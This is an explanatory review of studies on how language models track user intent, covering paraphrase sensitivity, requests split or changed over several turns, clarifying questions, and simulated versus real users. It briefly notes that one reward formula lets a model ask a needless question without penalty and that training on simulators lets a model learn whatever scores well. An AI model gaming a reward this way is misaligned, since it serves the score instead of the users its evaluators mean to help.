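GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation tasks in each of five areas: transport, personal finance, health, logistics and social planning. Each task had 12 intents and 10 paraphrases, and each model answered every combination 25 times. The paper's main text can be read as 24 tasks in total, but that would give only 72,000 answers per model, and the researchers collected about 354,000.

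To make the paraphrases, GPT-4.1 translated each question through two other languages and back into English. It discarded versions whose meaning had changed, and a program then picked the 10 most different from a pool of 500. Two people checked a sample of 200. One thought 95% had kept the original intent, and the other thought 91% had.

The five models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Google's Gemma 3. IS was about 20% for the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and both Gemmas. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the largest Llama. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so their MVS was lower.

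Three single tasks from the paper show how differently models can behave:

| Model and question | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B: bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B: daily waiting time, for various services | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 27B: monthly hours a city department spends on various tasks | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

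The small Llama gave almost the same wide spread of answers whether the question was about mornings or weekends. Gemma's failure on the third question would be harder for a user to notice, because each answer might look reasonable to someone who asked only once. When asked about the hours spent coordinating events, it usually answered about 40 with some wordings, usually 60 to 80 with others, and often more than 100 with the rest.

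The method also works for decisions if variance is replaced with entropy, which measures unpredictability across categories. Kunievsky and Evans had the same models act as loan officers for 12 invented applicants. The Gemma models' decisions depended mostly on the applicant. The largest Llama also responded strongly to the applicant, but some paraphrases of the instructions noticeably shifted its decisions about the same person. This sensitivity to wording matters for fairness if people with the same needs phrase them differently because of dialect or education.

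### Consistent and wrong

The index measures whether answers depend on the intent, so a model can score well with wrong answers. The paper gives the example of a model with economic data only up to 2020, which could answer every paraphrase of a question about 2023 with the same outdated figure. A model could also make much worse errors without changing its score, such as swapping its figures for walking with those for running, or multiplying every answer by ten.

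Kunievsky and Evans present the index as a complement to accuracy and suggest replacing the number in each answer with a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. AS then measures how much a model's errors depend on phrasing, which would be useful to a developer. But a high IS would no longer be desirable, because it would mean that the model is reliable for some intents and unreliable for others.

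The results also depend on the choice of tasks. The main tasks all ask for numerical estimates with no single right answer, because the method needs answers that vary. One task asks for the average body mass index of various groups, including adults and middle-aged adults. The true values for these two groups are probably close, so a model that understood the question perfectly would give similar answers and receive little IS for distinguishing them.

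Random sampling also affects the scores. The main experiment ran every model at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and lowering it reduced MU, especially in the small Llama models. Since the three shares add up to 1, some of the gap between 20% and 50% reflects how randomly the small models answer at that temperature. A developer can change that randomness without improving the models' understanding.

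Imperfect paraphrases are another source of error. If a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning, a model that detects the change should answer differently, but the method will count this as sensitivity to wording. Picking the 10 most different versions makes such shifts more likely. The researchers argue that imperfect paraphrases are unlikely to explain the differences between models, since every model received the same ones. But larger models may detect more of the shifts, which could account for part of their higher AS.

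Neither this study nor *Beyond Facts* tested reasoning models. Hao and colleagues left them out because of their cost and release dates. Reasoning models often restate a request before answering it, which might reduce both the omissions and the effect of wording.

The method's largest limitation is its definition of intent. In these tasks, a different intent always means a different word in the prompt, so the method tests understanding of the literal meaning more than the hidden purpose. The formal definition gives every prompt exactly one intent, so two tenants who type the same sentence for different purposes would count as wanting the same thing. A model can't distinguish their purposes from the sentence alone, so it would have to ask or learn more from what the tenant writes next.

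## 2025 to 2026: measuring intent that emerges over a conversation

The tenant's next message might give the date the heating failed, correct an earlier message, or make a new request, such as for a complaint to the council instead. Someone who has never written to a landlord may not know what they want from the letter until they read a draft. Benchmarks that put the whole request into one prompt can't test how a model handles any of this.

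Many conversations end after one turn. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split coding conversations from two public logs by topic. Of the 66,371 resulting conversations, 29% had more than one turn. In a sample of 378 of these multi-turn conversations, users became less satisfied and turned increasingly to fixing errors as the conversations grew longer. This doesn't show that length causes these problems, because a user who gets a good answer straight away has no reason to continue.

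### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models the same requests both in a single message and in pieces over several messages. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks, including Python programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each one into "shards". In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The answer is 5 hours. The sharded version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user then mentions his sister, his hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. Together the shards contain everything in the original, so the original answer key still works.

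GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. Whenever the tested model proposes a full answer, the software scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out, so the tested model often gets several attempts.

Fifteen models went through each instruction ten times in each format. On average they scored 39% lower, in relative terms, when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but no model in its results averaged anywhere near 90% over the six tasks, so the relative figure is safer.)

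The rewording explains little of this loss. The models kept 95% of their original scores when they got all the pieces in one message, as a list. The loss comes from spreading the information over several turns, and it appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with as few as two.

### Lost ability or lost reliability?

Because each model tried each instruction ten times, Laban and Hayashi could look at the spread of its scores as well as the average. They define

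aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

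However, the metrics bias the result in that direction. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run on them scores 0 or 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A fall from ten successes to five therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. The split does show that models can often still find the right answer, so starting again is worth a try. Laban and Hayashi advise users who get stuck to ask the model to consolidate everything they've said, then to paste the result into a new conversation.

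GPT-4o scored 59.1% on four of the tasks when it received the instructions in pieces. Its score rose to 76.6% when a last message repeated every piece, and to 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. So the earlier turns lower the score even when the model has all the information. According to Laban and Hayashi, models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Longer replies contain more of these assumptions. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer replies and did no better than the rest.

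The simulated user gives only one missing detail at a time, even if the model sensibly asks for all of them at once. It also doesn't object when the model makes a wrong assumption, and moves on to the next detail. Laban and Hayashi argue that real conversations are harder, because people misunderstand, get frustrated and don't always supply everything the model needs. That may be right, but a real person might also say "no, that's not what I meant" after the first bad answer.

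### Requests that change

People also change their requests. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations from three kinds of change:

- The user reveals a detail, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then adding that they are vegan.
- The user revises a detail, for example from New York to Brooklyn.
- The user switches to a related task, for example from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

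When a user's request changes during a conversation, it is hard to know the right final answer. Tack and colleagues solve this by taking a problem that already has an answer key and making it the final state of the conversation. A language model then writes the earlier turns, adding wrong details for the user to correct later and other tasks for the user to abandon. By the last turn the user has restored the original problem, so the original key applies to the last answer and no judge has to decide what the user wanted, but the method does not grade the answers before it.

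In the main experiment, each kind of change happens twice, for a total of seven turns. The table gives percentage scores for the original problem and for the changing conversation.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Search questions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
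| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

Oddly, GPT 5.5 loses 18.5 points on grade-school maths but only 6 on real software bugs. The software test has just 50 problems, so a 6-point loss is three problems and could be chance. An agent fixing a bug can also read the code, which contains much of what the user left out. Some models have also memorised fixes from SWE-bench Verified, so they may depend less on the conversation.

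The zeros are mostly due to a limit of 100 tool calls per turn, such as searching a file or running a test. GPT 5.1 used all of its calls, fewer than 4% of them to run or edit code and the rest to look around. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 also tended to reach the limit, so Tack and colleagues raised it to 200 for those two, which scored 76% and 72%. It isn't known what GPT 5.1 or Grok 4.20 would have scored with the higher limit. A zero means that an agent failed to finish, but it doesn't measure how well the agent understood the user.

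### Which changes do the damage

Switching tasks hurt most on the maths problems. GPT 5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed details piece by piece, 97% when the user only revised them and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. Revealing details this way lowered GPT 5.5's score by three points, compared with 21 points for GPT-4.1 on similar problems in the earlier study. The two set-ups differ, but newer models may have largely overcome that problem on easy maths. The problem remains on search questions, where revealing details alone lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%. That is worse than its 57% with all six changes, so adding changes doesn't lower scores as consistently as the paper suggests.

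The length of the conversation does not explain the drop in accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the maths problems in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. When Tack and colleagues extended the conversations to seven turns with messages that changed nothing, it solved 87.5%. When they added three more changes instead, it solved 82.0%.

After each turn, GPT 5.1 also had to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two new details, 96% after two corrections and 82% after two switches. Its accuracy on the maths problems after two switches was 87%, so losing track of the request could explain the whole drop. On the database tasks, however, restating the user's complete current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score after switches from 65% to 75%, short of the 80% it got without the conversation. The leftover context seems to distract the model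 even when it has the full request.

More reasoning barely helped, although it had driven models' gains on problems with verifiable answers. Turning on GPT 5.1's reasoning mode moved its score from 83% to 82% on the changing maths problems and from 64% to 66% on databases. Training on such conversations helped more. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning raised the small Qwen3-4B from 64% to 76% without lowering its score on the original problems, but the training used the same kind of artificial conversation as the test.

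The conversations are artificial. In most of the tests, a program assembles the user's messages from stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that," and the user ignores what the model has just said. Some of these conversations might confuse anyone, because after a switch the reader has to guess which of the old details still apply. The paper doesn't report how well people do on the same conversations.

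### Users who don't know yet

Both experiments assume that users can state each wish when its turn comes. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider users who can't. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the draft and can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" Asking which tone they mean doesn't help, because they don't know. After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realise they want something revealing but restrained.

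Kim and colleagues built a simulated user whose wishes form a tree that runs from general to specific, for example from "includes an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". At first the user knows only the most general wishes and can't mention the others. The user discovers a wish when the model names it in a question or satisfies it in a draft, provided that the user has already discovered the wish above it. For example, asking "What kind of animal?" doesn't help the user discover "a pet", but offering a choice between a pet and a wild animal does. Options that are related to a wish but don't match it bring the user gradually closer to discovering it.

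The discovery score for a conversation is

(d − a) / (b − a),

where d is the number of wishes the user discovered, a is the number that came out with every tested model and b is the number that came out with at least one. If the user discovered 9 wishes, 5 came out with every model and 13 with at least one, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. The formula removes wishes that are trivial or out of reach, but it also means that a model's score can change when somebody adds another model to the comparison.

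For the satisfaction score, the model writes a complete final version after five turns, and GPT-5.1 checks what share of the most specific wishes that version meets. Wishes that no model met are excluded.

To make each tree, Kim and colleagues had a language model list the properties of an existing story, article or drawing and then make them vaguer step by step. The most specific wishes are therefore the properties of one particular work, which becomes a new form of reference. A final version can score well with entirely different words, but an excellent story of another kind will fail.

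Kim and colleagues also trained models to discover what users want, giving each reply one point for every wish it uncovered and subtracting up to one point if it was too long. In creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% on discovery and 33.7% on satisfaction. The same model scored 39.0% and 30.8% when it was only prompted to help users find out what they want. A similar prompt made Llama-3.1-8B worse on all three types of task, because the model mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer.

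The researchers then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model led the original by only one person. Participants praised the trained model's suggestions, though some found them overwhelming.

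Users genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This supports the assumption that wishes mostly become more specific, at least over a short piece of creative writing. It also raises the question of how often real users revise and switch as much as the users in Tack and colleagues' paper do.

### Paying a model to ask

When users know what they want but haven't said it, a plain question is the obvious remedy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to put questions to a simulated user in the middle of its reasoning. A wrong final answer earns nothing. A right answer with no questions earns a base reward S, and a right answer after n questions earns

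S + S · H · (N − n) / (N − 1),

where N is the maximum number of questions and H, between 0 and 1, is another model's rating of how helpful they were. If N is 5, one perfectly helpful question doubles the reward to 2S, three bring 1.5S and five bring only S.

The formula discourages a second question but not a needless first one. As long as the final answer is right, asking one needless question never scores lower than asking none, and it scores higher if the judge finds the question at all helpful. So the formula doesn't quite teach the model to answer clear requests directly, although Chen and colleagues say it does.

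On mathematics problems that started from a vague request, the trained model got 32.7% right, compared with 20.8% for a version trained without a user to answer it. (The 32.7% is the model's score, although the abstract presents it as the improvement.) In document editing, the two versions had BLEU scores of 41.4 and 41.1, so the user's answers added almost nothing.

Involving a person too much in an agent's work can become a burden. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how large a part the person plays. Making the person an equal partner led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent had failed alone, but giving the person a still larger part brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. In one example, a customer wants to rebook on the cheapest economy flights. The agent working alone never asks about the cabin and keeps the old business-class booking. It gets the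 cabin right as an equal partner. It also does so when the customer leads, but takes 50% more turns.

### When to infer and when to ask

Whether a question is worth asking depends on whether the model could have worked out the answer itself. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented person, Jordan Avery. The agent gets 130 incomplete requests and a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done on the phone. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but only Jordan knows the time and party size.

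The researchers marked every missing detail as either inferable or known only to the user. This lets them score the questions as well as the result:

recall = (user-only details the agent asked about) / (all user-only details),

precision = (user-only details the agent asked about) / (all the agent's requests for information).

If an agent asks Jordan for the time and the name of the restaurant but not the party size, its recall and precision are both 1/2. Asking for the time twice would lower its precision to 1/3.

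Claude Opus 5 did best of seven agents. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. Its recall was 44%, so it failed to ask about more than half of what it couldn't have known. Some agents didn't notice there was anything to decide. When one was asked to book a round trip without being given dates, it accepted the dates the app had filled in. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking but then guessed.

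Ning and colleagues then added a step in which the agent has to look for gaps and ask about them before it starts.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

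Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose by nearly 15 points when it asked about one extra question per task. That extra question seems worthwhile for booking a flight, but less so for setting an alarm. The benchmark doesn't measure when the gain justifies the interruption, because Jordan, the simulated user, answers every question and never gets annoyed.

Giving the agent more of the log doesn't solve the problem either. It helped Qwen3.8-27B infer preferences and avoid pointless questions, but the agent also stopped asking some of the questions it needed to ask, and recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

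### Would this user be satisfied?

Jordan's preferences are fixed in advance, so a rubric can check them. Real people's differences are less clear-cut, and one person may welcome a short recommendation that another finds useless. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 replies that 90 people, mostly Chinese students, had rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning new skills.

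Their evaluator, a prompted Qwen3-8B, reads a person's ratings of replies on other topics and writes a short memory of what raises a reply from 3 to 4, and from 4 to 5, for that person. It then scores replies on the new topic, and a final step adjusts the scores to the person's usual spread of ratings.

The evaluator's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best general judge, which knew nothing about the person. But reusing the person's score for a similar past reply reached 0.33, so much of the gain may come from knowing who rates generously and who rates harshly. The memory helped more with finding replies that had left the person dissatisfied, where the evaluator's F1 score was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for reusing old scores and 0.30 for the best general judge.

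A correlation of 0.36 means that the evaluator accounts for about 13% of the variation in ratings. Wang and colleagues still use it to rank current models on 300 replies, placing Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call this a screening step that can't replace human evaluation, which is fair, because averaging over 300 replies won't remove any bias the evaluator may have toward one model's style. The ratings also have the faults of momentary approval, since users gave them before cooking the meal or giving the present.

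### Simulated users compared with real ones

These ratings came from real users, but most of the other results depend on simulated ones. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that direct comparisons between the two were still scarce. Several have appeared since, and their results don't all agree.

The most favourable result for simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. When the simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments. *MirrorBench* (2026) calls the two tasks narrow and lists common faults of simulated users: they are wordy, slip out of their role and don't stick consistently to their goals.

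*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a language model normally plays the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative, sounded alike and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did, so they inflate measured satisfaction as well as success rates.

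Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the scores. Simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests only with simulated users could easily miss that a product works less well for these groups.

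These findings are compatible with Dou and colleagues' result, because a simulator that is too easy for every assistant can inflate all their success rates and still rank them roughly correctly.

The same reasoning supports the main finding of Laban and Hayashi, who compare a model with itself. Their simulated user supplies the same facts in both formats. They checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors in the simulation had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of them. The drop is real, but the 39% figure does not estimate how much performance falls in ordinary use. Tack and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of an overly helpful simulator because their user follows a script, but their figures depend on the mix of changes they chose for that script.

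A check of the simulated Jordan's answers in iPrefBench found that 96.6% were correct and revealed nothing extra. That is reliable enough to show that agents fail to ask for what they need, but the simulation can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate. A real Jordan might also have mentioned the size of the party without being asked.

Training on simulated users is riskier than testing with them, because a model can learn whatever scores well with the simulator. Chen and colleagues report gains from training on simulated users, and they measured those gains with simulated users too. Kim and colleagues also tested with other language models playing the user, and their trained models kept their lead. But these simulated users still had the same kind of tree of hidden wishes. A discovery score depends on this tree because nobody can count the wishes that a real person has yet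 to discover.
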